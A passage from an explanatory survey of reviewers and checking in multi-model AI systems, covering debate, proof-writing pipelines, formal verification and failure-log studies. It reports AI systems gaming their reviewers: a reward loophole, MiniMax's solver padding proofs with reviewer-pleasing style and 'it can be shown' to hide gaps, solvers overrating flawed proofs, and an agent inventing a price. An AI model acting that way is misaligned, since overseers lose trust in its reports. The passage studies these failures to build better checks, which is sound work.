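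Early errors are also harder to recognise later. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, inserted 346 false statements into the first stage of a four-stage system for financial analysis. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of them at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth. By then, the system might have used a false figure in a calculation and based a written conclusion on the result.

In the museum problem, Solver A's mistaken £11 ticket price is easy to spot when the subtraction is shown. If a reviewer receives only the conclusion that no group of ten or more matches the bill, they have to recalculate the discounted price to find the mistake.

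When Singh and Pawar's system checked the work at each handover, 16.2% of the errors survived. When it used the same checking tools only at the end, 58.4% survived, just 2.3 percentage points fewer than with no checking. This is good evidence for checking work before other participants build on it. But several checks give more chances to catch an error than one, so the timing may not explain the whole difference.

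Studies of this kind need to distinguish spreading an error from reporting it, because otherwise a good reviewer would look like a source of errors. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a team of three models planning a trip, with errors planted in the work of some participants. The model that scored the team's messages marked participants as wrong when they pointed out a teammate's error, because their messages repeated it.

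### Participants with false information

A participant can also mislead others while following its instructions correctly. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some members of a group a false passage about the question, presented as extra information. Each group had three copies of the same model (Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B). The questions covered common sense, factual knowledge and moral judgement.

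Such a passage lowered a single model's accuracy by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant passages usually changed accuracy by no more than 6 points, so the length of the extra text was not the main cause of the drop.

Debates appeared to resist the false information when only one of the three copies of the model had read it. But a vote among three separate answers, one of them from a copy that had read it, did at least as well, and did 7 to 12 points better on moral questions. In the vote, the two copies that hadn't read the false information could outvote the third, while in the debate the third sometimes persuaded them.

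When two or all three members had read the passage, however, debate beat voting by up to 24 points for GLM and GPT-OSS, although Llama benefited on fewer tasks. When all three had read it, debate still scored 16 to 45 points below a single model that hadn't read it.

The misinformed member had more influence because it disagreed more often and because of when it spoke. A member who disagreed with it was no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's. Other members adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

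Becker and colleagues then added a reviewer that listed unsupported claims before the vote in debates with one misinformed member. This changed 2–25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on moral questions by 7 or 8 points for two of the models. Becker and colleagues attribute the failure to timing, since the members had already stated their solutions before the review.

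A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable worked better and needed much less computation. With voting, it recovered up to 18 points when all three members had read the false passage, and it did not significantly reduce performance when the passage was true. A system that can identify outside material can therefore warn its solvers to be sceptical of it before they start. Llama wrote the passages, and the debate experiments used only those that GPT-OSS and GLM had judged misleading, so ordinary mistakes in source material would probably do less damage.

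Models can also abandon correct answers when no one has planted misleading information. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of Qwen3-4B judged answers together. When they initially disagreed, wrong arguments from the others swayed a correct copy in 35–40% of cases, and the debate was slightly less accurate than a single copy (87.0% against 87.8%). *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites studies in which models abandoned correct reasoning because another participant seemed more capable or expert. A system can reduce this particular risk by hiding who wrote what, as Misaghi and colleagues did with their panels of diagnoses.

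### Getting the right answer out of a discussion

After the participants criticise one another, the system still has to choose a final answer. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), drawing on *Debate or Vote*, identifies this step as the bottleneck in debate.

According to *When Debate Helps*, at least one participant has to propose the right answer, and the system then has to select it. The paper uses the term *recoverable headroom* for the share of questions on which someone proposes the right answer but the majority vote is wrong. The museum problem is an example, since Solver B proposed the right answer, ten, and the other two proposed eight. The measure depends only on the answers, so it includes this problem even though B's argument for ten was bad.

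The gain from debate over an initial vote is then:

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the recoverable headroom, and R is the share of questions in it that the debate gets right. N is the share of questions for which no model initially proposed the right answer, and I is the share of those that the debate still gets right. V is the share of questions that the initial vote gets right, and L is the share of those that the debate then gets wrong.

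In one experiment, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions from several academic subjects and debated for five rounds. The numbers of questions were:

| Before the debate | Questions | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| The vote was right | 217 | 211 |
| Someone was right, but the vote was wrong | 35 | 16 |
| Nobody was right | 48 | 2 |
| Total | 300 | 229 |

The debate therefore produced 12 more correct answers, a gain of 4 points. Most of the new correct answers were already present before the debate began, but it still missed more than half of the correct answers that the vote had missed.

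The researchers also followed twenty combinations of groups and question sets, all using copies or altered copies of Qwen3-4B. Before debate, at least one participant had the right answer on 84.0% of questions and the vote selected it on 76.1%, which left 7.9 points of recoverable headroom. After five rounds, the headroom was only 1.1 points. Part of the drop came from the vote improving to 78.2%, but most came from the loss of right answers, since at least one participant was now right on only 79.3% of questions.

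To test whether a better way of choosing would have been enough without debate, the researchers applied the system's final selection step, a majority vote with a judge only to break ties, to the initial answers. It scored 76.5% on these and 78.5% after three rounds of debate, so debate added about two points. Further rounds did not help.

This is a small gain for a lot of computation. In a separate comparison with roughly the same number of model calls, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% with Qwen3-4B and a vote among 20 answers averaged 71.6%. Most of that difference came from one set of 60 moral questions, where debate scored 50% and voting scored 30%. Without that set, debate led by less than one percentage point. The comparison also counts calls rather than tokens, which favours debate.

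A further experiment tested whether participants respond to good arguments or only to the number of peers on each side. The researchers picked cases where at least one initial answer was right and at least one was wrong, and kept those answers fixed. Three messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5% on average. That increase could reflect conformity, since the messages supported an answer the researchers already knew was right.

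A better test compared correct and incorrect explanations of equal length, with the answers removed from both. In all four combinations of model and question set, the models were more inclined towards the right answer after correct explanations than after incorrect ones. These small models therefore respond to the content of an argument to some extent.

Systems don't act on correct criticism and resist misleading criticism reliably enough for debate to always help. With OLMo3-7B on competition mathematics, all four groups could have gained between 3.3 and 6.3 points through debate, but each ended 0.3 to 1.7 points below its initial vote.

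The selection step in these systems also could not choose a right answer held by a minority, because the judge ruled only on ties. By the fifth round, the participants agreed unanimously on 96% of questions, so the judge had little to decide. A system could instead save the first-round answers and show them to the synthesiser along with the later criticism. The synthesiser would then have more right answers to choose from, but it would need to recognise a sound minority argument that the other participants had rejected.

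## Review in systems that write mathematical proofs

Systems that write proofs can't rely on a majority vote, so they use reviewers to choose which proof to keep and when to stop searching. Mathematics competitions are a good test of this review because human experts mark the proofs.

Huang and Yang's loop uses a reviewer with no special training and requires five clean reviews. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with each of three models. Choosing the best of 32 attempts had scored 21–38%.

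MathArena, an independent evaluation platform, later ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. The model scored 94.5% with the loop, ranking third against 434 human participants, and 57.7% without it, ranking 92nd. Although neither this test nor the IMO test measured the reviewer itself, this result is stronger evidence because outsiders ran the test and the competition took place after the code was public.

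### A second reviewer to check the objections

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a reviewer specifically for proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. The reviewer had to list a proof's faults and then predict the score, and its reward was:

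reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

This reward has a loophole, because a reviewer that scores a flawed proof 0 earns it in full even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. Such a review would give the solver no real fault to repair.

To close the loophole, the researchers trained a second reviewer to check whether each fault the first one reports exists and whether the faults justify the score. During training, the first reviewer's reward is multiplied by the second's rating. The average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The second reviewer also supplied these quality marks, so part of the rise could come from the first reviewer learning to write reviews that the second rates highly.

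The solver also learned to review its own work. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate reviewer could easily find flaws. Its new reward was:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its own review

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0.5. If the solver gives it 0.5 and describes the faults properly, the reward is 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If the solver calls the proof perfect, the reward is at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. The solver therefore gets more reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and the most for fixing it.

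In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the human ones. The system reviewed each proof many times and used the second reviewer to check the objections. A proof with no confirmed objection was labelled correct. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but a flawed proof would also have been labelled correct in the training data if every review missed the error.

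For each of the hardest contest problems, the same model wrote 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times, and used the objections to revise the highest-scoring proofs. It repeated this until one proof passed all 64 reviews, up to a limit of 16 rounds. Human experts then marked the results. The system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

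Requiring a proof to pass all 64 reviews is demanding. If the reviews were independent, a flawed proof that each review had a 90% chance of accepting would pass them all about 0.1% of the time, but a correct proof that each review had only a 1% chance of rejecting would fail almost half the time. In practice, reviews share errors, which weakens the protection against flawed proofs.

### When a solver learns to satisfy its reviewer

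A reviewer that works well on a fixed set of proofs can get worse once a solver trains against it. *MaxProof*, an article by the AI company MiniMax about its proof system, describes this happening with the company's M2 models. During training, a single reviewer scored each proof against a marking scheme, and MiniMax compared its scores with those of an independent scorer. The share of proofs that the reviewer scored high (at least 0.7) and the independent scorer scored low (at most 0.3) rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%.

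The average length of the proofs had also nearly tripled, from 3,500 to 10,000 characters. The share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%, and 70–80% had headings such as "Step 1" or "Verification". The model had learned the style that the reviewer scored highly, and some proofs used phrases such as "it can be shown" to cover a missing derivation.

For its next model, M3, MiniMax prioritized avoiding false accepts over average accuracy. A program first gives zero to malformed or overlong proofs. A model then rewrites the rest in a standard format, so that style has less influence. Two different models produce three reviews, some with a marking scheme and some without, and the proof gets the lowest score. If the reviews give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the proof gets 0.2, whereas an average would give it 0.63.

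MiniMax used outside models as reviewers at this stage because its own were too unreliable. It then trained M3 to review proofs using their reviews, with 70% of the reward for finding the same errors and 30% for reaching the same verdict. A model trained only on verdicts might have learned to judge proofs by superficial features.

In *MaxProof*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the finished system scored 35 out of 42 on IMO 2025 and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The model M3 acts as solver, reviewer and judge. In a typical run, it writes 32 proofs and reviews each four times. In each round, it takes four promising proofs and writes two revisions of each, one that patches the faults and one that rewrites the argument. It stops early only when at least two proofs have passed all their reviews, because a single proof with a perfect score might still be wrong.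 A knockout tournament then picks the final proof.

A single attempt by the same model scored 27 and 26, according to Engineer's Codex, so the search added eight and ten points. Some of that gain must come from writing many more proofs. MiniMax says some of the largest improvements came from telling the reviewer to separate what the proof says from what the reviewer worked out for itself. Huang and Yang's ban on repairing a proof while reviewing it probably helps for the same reason.

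### NVIDIA's system at the 2026 Olympiad

The most detailed record of a proof reviewer at work comes from Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, who entered a system in the 2026 IMO. It uses three versions of one NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3 Ultra:

- The *general* version is the one that NVIDIA released to the public.
- The *SFT* version (for supervised fine-tuning) learned to imitate worked proofs, revisions and reviews. The proofs came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from another family.
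- The *RL* version (for reinforcement learning) practised writing proofs and learned from the scores they received.

The system had no formal proof checker, no code and no internet access. It handled each problem as follows:

1. Each version writes 128 proofs, using eight prompts that suggest different strategies. This gives 384 proofs.
2. The SFT and RL versions each review every proof eight times and score it 1, 0.5 or 0. The gate accepts a proof only if all 16 reviews give it 1.
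3. If no proof passes, the system picks up to 16 of the highest-scoring proofs and attaches up to eight written reviews to each. All three versions then revise each proof four times, which gives up to 192 new proofs.
4. The new proofs go through the same 16 reviews. The search ends after the round in which a proof passes, or after eight rounds.
5. Each version can contribute one accepted proof to the final selection. All three versions mark each finalist 16 times on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7, and the system submits the one with the highest average. If no proof passed, it submits the highest-ranked proof from the search.

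Official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one above the cutoff for a gold medal. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The run used about 2.3 billion tokens and 4,800 hours of GPU time.

The searches for the four solved problems ended because a proof passed the panel. The searches for Problems 3 and 6 ran until the contest ended, which implies that the panel never accepted a proof of either. If so, the panel was right about all six problems.

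Using several versions as solvers also seems to have helped. On a development set of 30 problems, 256 first-round proofs by the RL version scored 139 out of 210 when the system picked the best proof for each problem. When 64 longer proofs by the SFT version replaced half of them, the score rose to 159 for about the same number of tokens. The two versions solved partly different problems, even though they started from the same model.

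### How strict the panel should be

Moshkov and colleagues tested several acceptance rules on 300 proofs from the development set: all 25 that the panel had accepted and 275 that it had not. A jury of three other models decided which proofs were correct. The published rates imply that 123 were correct and 177 were not, which gives the last column:

| Reviewers | Votes needed | False accepts | False rejects | Accepted proofs that are correct |
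|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 95 of 151 (63%) |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 44 of 66 (67%) |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 38 of 46 (83%) |
| RL and SFT | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| RL and SFT | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 50 of 80 (63%) |
| RL and SFT | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 85 of 130 (65%) |

If two dissenting votes are allowed, the system accepts 27 more correct proofs and 28 more incorrect ones. By the acceptance formula, a unanimous vote multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by about 17, while 14 votes out of 16 multiply them by 2.4.

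The RL version is a more lenient reviewer than the SFT version, but it still improves the panel. The SFT version alone accepted eight incorrect proofs, and the RL version's reviews blocked six of them. Adding eight votes from the general version to the panel removed only two more proofs, both correct.

The two reviewers also tended to accept the same correct proofs. The panel accepted 23 correct proofs, but would have accepted about 14 if the reviewers' verdicts had been independent. With this kind of overlap, a panel rejects fewer correct proofs.

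These rates are useful for comparing rules but not for predicting results on ordinary proofs. The 300 proofs included an unusually large share of difficult ones with high scores. They also came from only 30 problems, so the uncertainty is large. For example, the 95% interval for the false-accept rate with 14 votes runs from 6.5% to 27.9%.

#### Why false rejects cost less here

The system can tolerate a gate that rejects 81% of correct proofs because it makes hundreds of attempts and needs only one to pass. The same gate would be useless in a system that made one attempt. Suppose a search produces ten correct proofs and ten wrong ones, the rates in the table apply to them, and the verdicts are independent. With the unanimous rule, there is an 87% chance that at least one correct proof passes and an 11% chance that at least one wrong proof does. With 14 votes, the chances are over 99% for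 a correct proof and 84% for a wrong one.

A false accept stops the search, and no later stage writes new proofs for that problem. After a false reject, the search continues, and the rejected proof normally keeps its high average score. The system can revise it in the next round or submit it at the end if nothing passes. On the development set, the panel accepted a proof for 25 of the 30 problems. For the other five, the jury still gave the highest-ranked rejected proofs 21 of the 35 available points.

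False rejects do this little harm only if the system keeps the work it rejects. In a separate experiment, Moshkov and colleagues tried to save computation by giving each first-round proof three quick reviews and discarding all but the top 32. They looked at problems that the standard system had solved after at least one round of revision and traced each accepted proof back to its first draft. The quick reviews would have discarded that draft in 44% of cases.

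#### Errors that every vote missed

The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 accepted proofs. One lost a point for a minor formality. The other scored zero because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument, in which columns were rearranged as if this could not affect the result. An explicit counterexample shows that its supposedly optimal answer is wrong.

A flawed proof may use a step that is valid in many other proofs. For example, if a problem depends only on the total of each row in a grid, a solver can put the columns in any convenient order. If the problem also restricts which cells may be neighbours, reordering the columns can violate that restriction. A reviewer has to notice that the familiar step doesn't apply.

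All 16 reviews on the panel gave this proof full marks, and so did eight more reviews by the general version, so a stricter threshold could not have led to its rejection. A reviewer able to run code might have found the counterexample by testing small cases.

The jury found this error, but it also misses some kinds of error. It consisted of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which marked each proof separately. If their marks differed by more than two points, each model marked the proof again after reading the others' assessments. The proof's final mark was the lowest of the three.

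This jury gave the system's contest proofs about 32 points, the same as the system's own reviewers and two more than the official graders. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, which received about four points in total from each set of AI graders and two from the official graders. So models from four developers made the same error, despite a marking rule designed to be harsh. The unanimous panel's real false accept rate could therefore be higher than 1.1%.

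The few human marks available are encouraging. All four contest proofs that apparently passed the panel earned full marks. Experts also marked 14 proofs that an earlier version of the system had accepted, and found 13 fully correct. The other was for a problem whose statement lacked some assumptions.

The researchers left the search running after the contest. It produced a better proof of Problem 6 after almost eight and a half hours, but the panel did not accept it. Human mathematicians grading without the official marking scheme gave the proof four points out of seven, so the panel was right not to treat it as complete.

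### From contests to research

Contest problems have short solutions and clear statements, but research problems often depend on a large literature, and a system may be unable to solve most of the ones it attempts. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, tested Google DeepMind's Aletheia on research problems. Aletheia has a solver, a reviewer and a reviser, all built from calls to a Gemini model. They take turns until the reviewer approves a solution or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

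The researchers found that a model could spot flaws it had missed while solving the problem if it reviewed the finished solution separately from the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long record of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

Aletheia scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level problems without tools. Deep Think, a Google system that explores several ideas in parallel, used the same underlying model and scored lower at every level of computation the researchers tried. This is some of the best evidence that using computation for a review loop can work better than using it for more solving, although the researchers could not control Aletheia's computation exactly and its instructions differed from Deep Think's.

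A second comparison is less convincing because the researchers chose 13 research problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, which was bound to favour Aletheia. Deep Think solved 8 of them, using about twice as much computation.

The 13 problems came from a much larger test on 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia's reviewer approved solutions to 212 of them. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200:

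| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 (68.5%) |
| Correct, but for a reading of the question that Erdős did not intend | 50 (25.0%) |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 (6.5%) |

The reviewer probably passed flawed solutions less often than these figures suggest, because almost all the solutions it judged were probably wrong. If Aletheia found no correct solution to the 488 problems for which it returned nothing, the reviewer passed a flawed solution for about 22% of the problems Aletheia could not solve, or 28% if solutions that misread the question count as flawed.

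The 50 misread questions are a different kind of failure, because each argument was valid and a reviewer that checked only the steps was right to pass it. Feng and colleagues found that the model tended to interpret ambiguous questions in whichever way made them easiest to answer. A reviewer built on the same model may well accept the same interpretation.

Only four of the 13 successes were new solutions, and two of those answered just part of a question. The other nine problems already had solutions in the literature.

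Later versions of Aletheia did better on FirstProof, a set of ten research questions whose authors had solved them but not yet published the solutions. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran the system twice, each time with a different Gemini model. Both runs returned solutions to the same six problems and no others. By majority expert opinion, four of the six were correct in one run and five in the other. Together, the runs solved all six, though the experts disagreed about one. The researchers used their own judgement to choose between the two runs' solutions.

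Gemini 3 Deep Think had also given every solution an extra review, in which it rejected one wrong solution to a seventh problem. It classified a solution to Problem 7 as fixable and revised it, but experts found that the revised version still had a critical flaw. It marked two other solutions as correct, but the experts did not accept them because one lacked detail and the other was based on a misreading of the question.

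A system that withholds doubtful work saves experts a lot of time. In *Can a Lightweight Automated AI Pipeline Solve Research-Level Mathematical Problems?*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted Huang and Yang's loop to newer models and required it to cite sources. The system reported solutions to all ten FirstProof problems. It wrote them in minutes, but the researchers took hours to check one, Problem 4, and left the other nine unchecked. They argue that the rest are probably right because the system had reported failure on famous open conjectures. This is weak support, since a model may have learned that those conjectures are open.

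The check of Problem 4 also leaves doubts. The problem is to decide whether an inequality about a certain quantity holds for polynomials of every degree. The system's answer was no, because in degree 1 the quantity is always 1 and the inequality becomes 1 ≥ 1 + 1. But the same derivation makes the quantity zero in every higher degree whenever the roots are distinct, so the inequality would involve dividing by zero. Research mathematicians are unlikely to have meant that, so the system may have solved a misstated version of the problem.

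### What formal checking adds

Style and familiar-looking steps don't affect whether Lean, a formal proof checker, accepts a proof. In the experiments in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a program combines the model's proof with the original statement of the theorem, so the model can't replace the theorem with an easier one. The program rejects any proof that produces an error or uses "sorry", a Lean command that lets an unproved claim stand. The researchers also searched all 7,217 accepted proofs for other ways of cheating, such as adding new axioms, and found none.

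A formal proof checker's mistakes are almost all rejections of sound work. It rejects a proof that takes too long to check, and a valid argument in ordinary language until someone translates it into formal language. Meng and colleagues' attempt to translate their system's solution to one contest problem, about eight students and three exam subjects, ran to more than 5,000 lines.

OpenAI's recent releases show why formal proofs matter when a model produces mathematics in bulk. In August 2026, the company published solutions to ten open problems, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that all ten came with proofs in Lean. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they covered 372 groups of results, out of about 4,000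 problems the model had attempted. Only some of these results had formal proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error, such as a plus where there should be a minus, is easy to miss in a long argument. Lean would reject any step that depended on it, unless the formal statement contained the same error. The share withdrawn (0.4%) can't be used as an error rate because it counts only problems found within a day.

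Developers can combine the two approaches by having a model write a proof in ordinary language and a second system translate it into Lean. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated GPT-5.2 Pro's proofs of several Erdős problems this way. An expert then has to check only that the formal statement matches the question, instead of reading the whole proof. That check is still necessary, because Lean could have accepted Aletheia's answers to all 50 misread Erdős questions if someone had formalised the questions as Aletheia understood them.

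## Evidence from failure logs and commercial products

Most multi-model systems do work that has no proof checker or official graders, such as writing software or researching a question on the web. When such a system fails, the best evidence of what went wrong is its log, which records every message, tool call and verdict. Researchers usually read a sample of logs by hand, name each kind of failure they find and agree on definitions. They then label a much larger set of logs, often using a language model.

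### What goes wrong in the logs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 logs from seven open-source systems for programming, mathematics and general tasks. Each run used one model in every role, most often GPT-4o. Six experts read 150 of the logs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 types of failure.

Three experts then labelled the same logs separately, five at a time, and revised the definitions whenever they disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

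kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts reached 0.88, which is high, but this covers only 15 logs, and they had been settling their differences as they went along. They reached 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to develop the definitions.

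OpenAI's o1 labelled the full set. It agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, but chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, judging by its kappa of 0.77, because most types of failure are absent from most logs. It missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and 17% of the failures it reported were ones the experts had not marked.

Three of the 14 types concern checking:

| Type of failure | Share of all labelled failures |
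|---|---|
| The run ends before the task is finished | 6.2% |
| Checking is missing or incomplete | 8.2% |
| Checking takes place but is wrong | 9.1% |

Together they make up 23.5% of the failure labels. An earlier version of the study, with just over 200 logs, reported 21.3%, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes. Both figures are shares of labels rather than of failed runs, because one run can have several labels. Ending too early is not always a reviewer's fault, so the share that clearly concerns review is closer to 17%.

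The most common failure was repeating completed steps (15.7%), followed by acting in a way that contradicted the stated reasoning (13.2%). Ignoring another participant's input made up only 1.9% of failures. This is consistent with the low uptake that Yang and colleagues found in their pipeline, because a solver can ignore a correct criticism only if a reviewer makes one, and many reviewers in these logs made few correct criticisms.

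Cemri and colleagues found that many reviewers did only superficial checks, such as confirming that a program compiled or looking for leftover "TODO" comments, even when told to be thorough. In one system, ChatDev, an unusable chess program passed review because nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check of whether the program met the user's overall goal, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6%. The test set had only 30 tasks and the added check used extra model calls, so the result hints at what reviewers should check but doesn't measure how much review helps.

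The percentages can't be turned into false accept rates either, because they count only the errors that got through, not the errors that reviewers caught or the correct work they passed. They may also not apply to every kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the participants in these systems shared a coordinator and a workspace, and that some of the failures can't arise when each participant keeps a private record.

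### Finding the step that caused the failure

A failed run may contain several mistakes, only one of which caused the failure. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) define the decisive step as the earliest one at which a single correct action would have made the run succeed, and they hold the agent that acted at that step responsible.

This definition undercounts reviewers' mistakes. Suppose Solver A writes that a discounted museum ticket costs £11, a reviewer accepts the line, and the system answers eight. Correcting the subtraction would have fixed the answer, and correcting the reviewer's verdict probably would have too. Under the definition, only the solver is at fault, because its mistake came first. Cemri and colleagues' labels would also include the reviewer's mistake. The definition also assigns no fault when two separate mistakes would each have ruined the run,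 because correcting either one alone would not have fixed the answer.

AgentLocate is itself a small review system. A judge reads the log of a failed run and identifies a participant and a step as responsible for the failure. Three evaluators, all the same model with different instructions, read the log and the judge's proposal, and each gives its own answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system adds up the confidence scores for each answer and selects the answer with the highest total. It then trains the judge on the whole exchange, and the trained judge works alone on new logs.

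These are the results with Qwen2.5-7B in every role, when the judge saw the whole log at once. The short runs averaged about 9 steps and the long ones about 50:

| Method | Short runs: right participant | Short runs: right step | Long runs: right participant | Long runs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 38.1% | 19.0% | 29.2% | 16.7% |
| Vote of the three evaluators | 52.4% | 28.6% | 45.8% | 12.5% |
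| Judge trained on the correct labels | 54.8% | 23.8% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Judge trained on the evaluators' feedback | 69.0% | 38.1% | 62.5% | 16.7% |

The evaluators' feedback trained a better judge than the correct labels did, which is odd because the evaluators named the wrong participant about half the time. Xia and colleagues suggest that a written explanation teaches more than a bare label. That may be right, but judging by the percentages, there were only 42 short test runs and 24 long ones, so the gap on short runs is six cases. Changing the number of evaluators from three to five lowered the score from 69.0% to 52.4%, and using seven raised it to 66.7%. Such large swings suggest that luck played a large part.

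On the long runs, training didn't help the judge find the exact step, which it found in 4 of 24 runs both before and after. When the trained judge was shown the log one step at a time, it found the exact step in 9 of 24, but a developer would still have to read most long logs by hand.

In the short runs, three of the five methods tested, including AgentLocate, wrongly blamed the participant called the verification expert more often than any other participant. The verification expert was also among the most common true causes of failure. Xia and colleagues think that earlier mistakes often first become visible when someone tries to check the work, so the judge blames the checker instead of the participant who made the mistake.

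In one of their examples, a user asks how much money someone could make by collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. A recycling expert tries several times to find the price and fails. The validation expert, which acts as the reviewer, then puts in an assumed price, and this is the decisive mistake. It later recommends checking Wikipedia again, but it has no power to stop the system, and the run ends with an answer based on the assumed price.

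### Unsupported claims behind correct answers

Logs of successful runs also contain errors. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) examines a single model, Search-R1, that alternates between searching Wikipedia and reasoning about the results. People checked 500 runs on each of three sets of questions that require several facts, guided by labels a language model had suggested.

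| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the right answer | 56.2% | 38.8% | 11.2% |
| Of these, runs free of step errors | 80.4% | 44.9% | 56.3% |
| Of these, runs with a claim that came from no document | 11.3% | 21.6% | 31.0% |
| Of these, runs with a claim drawn from an irrelevant document | 4.3% | 29.9% | 9.1% |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, about half of the correct answers involved a claim that the documents didn't support. The MuSiQue percentages are less reliable because they come from only about 56 runs.

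An unsupported claim can still be true, since the model may have remembered the fact from its training. The fault is then a justification gap rather than a critical error, but it still matters to a user who wants to follow a citation to its source.

Jeon and colleagues then tested reviewers on the same logs. GPT-4.1-mini, used as a generative judge, was usually right when it reported an error but missed 38–44% of the faulty runs. Their own method, GraphRail, uses a language model only to convert the question, the documents and the reasoning into short statements of the form "subject, relation, object". A program then compares the statements and reports problems such as a claim that conflicts with a document or a needed fact that is missing. With its mid-sized model, GraphRail missed 4% of faulty runs on HotpotQA.

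However, it seems to have achieved this by objecting to nearly everything. The published figures imply these rates on HotpotQA, where 54.8% of the runs contained an error:

| Reviewer | Faulty runs accepted | Sound runs rejected | Accepted runs that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44% | 14% | 62% |
| GraphRail | 4% | 84% | 77% |

GraphRail scores 94.3 on F6, the paper's main measure, which penalises missed errors far more heavily than false alarms. A reviewer that rejected every run without reading it would score 97.8.

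GraphRail's objections can still be useful even if they only prompt another search. When the researchers sent its reports back to Search-R1 during a run, accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 38.8% to about 46%. With ReAct, another way of organising search, similar feedback lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop to ReAct's format, in which the feedback ran together with the text of the retrieved documents.

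### Microsoft's Critique and Council

Outsiders can't study most commercial systems this way. Cemri and colleagues wanted to include Manus, a commercial assistant, but had to leave it out because they could not get full logs. The evidence on commercial products is mostly what companies choose to describe and the benchmark scores they publish.

Microsoft sells one of the clearest examples of a reviewer from a different model family. Its Researcher tool, part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, writes reports from the web and a customer's own files. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes two modes the company added in March 2026.

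In the Critique mode of Microsoft's Researcher, one model plans the research, searches and writes a draft. Before the user sees the draft, a second model checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report covers everything the user wanted, and whether a precise citation supports each key claim. According to Microsoft's roadmap entry *Critique in Researcher* (2026), GPT drafts and Claude reviews.

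The reviewer makes the corrections itself, like the inspector that Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested. If Claude deletes a true claim or misreads a source, the mistake goes straight to the user, and the announcement mentions no later check to catch it.

The Council mode leaves the decision to the reader. A model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each write a full report, and a third call, the judge, summarises where the two reports agree, where they differ and what each one found alone. Readers can see both reports, so they can find a correct point made in only one of them even if the judge overlooks it. The points of agreement may still be wrong, since models from different families often make the same mistakes.

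#### The DRACO results

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields, drawn from anonymised real requests. Researchers at Perplexity, a rival company, and several academics released it in February 2026. A grader scores each report against criteria written for that task, covering factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation and citations. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the grader, the strictest of the three tried in the DRACO paper, and averaged the scores from five runs per task.

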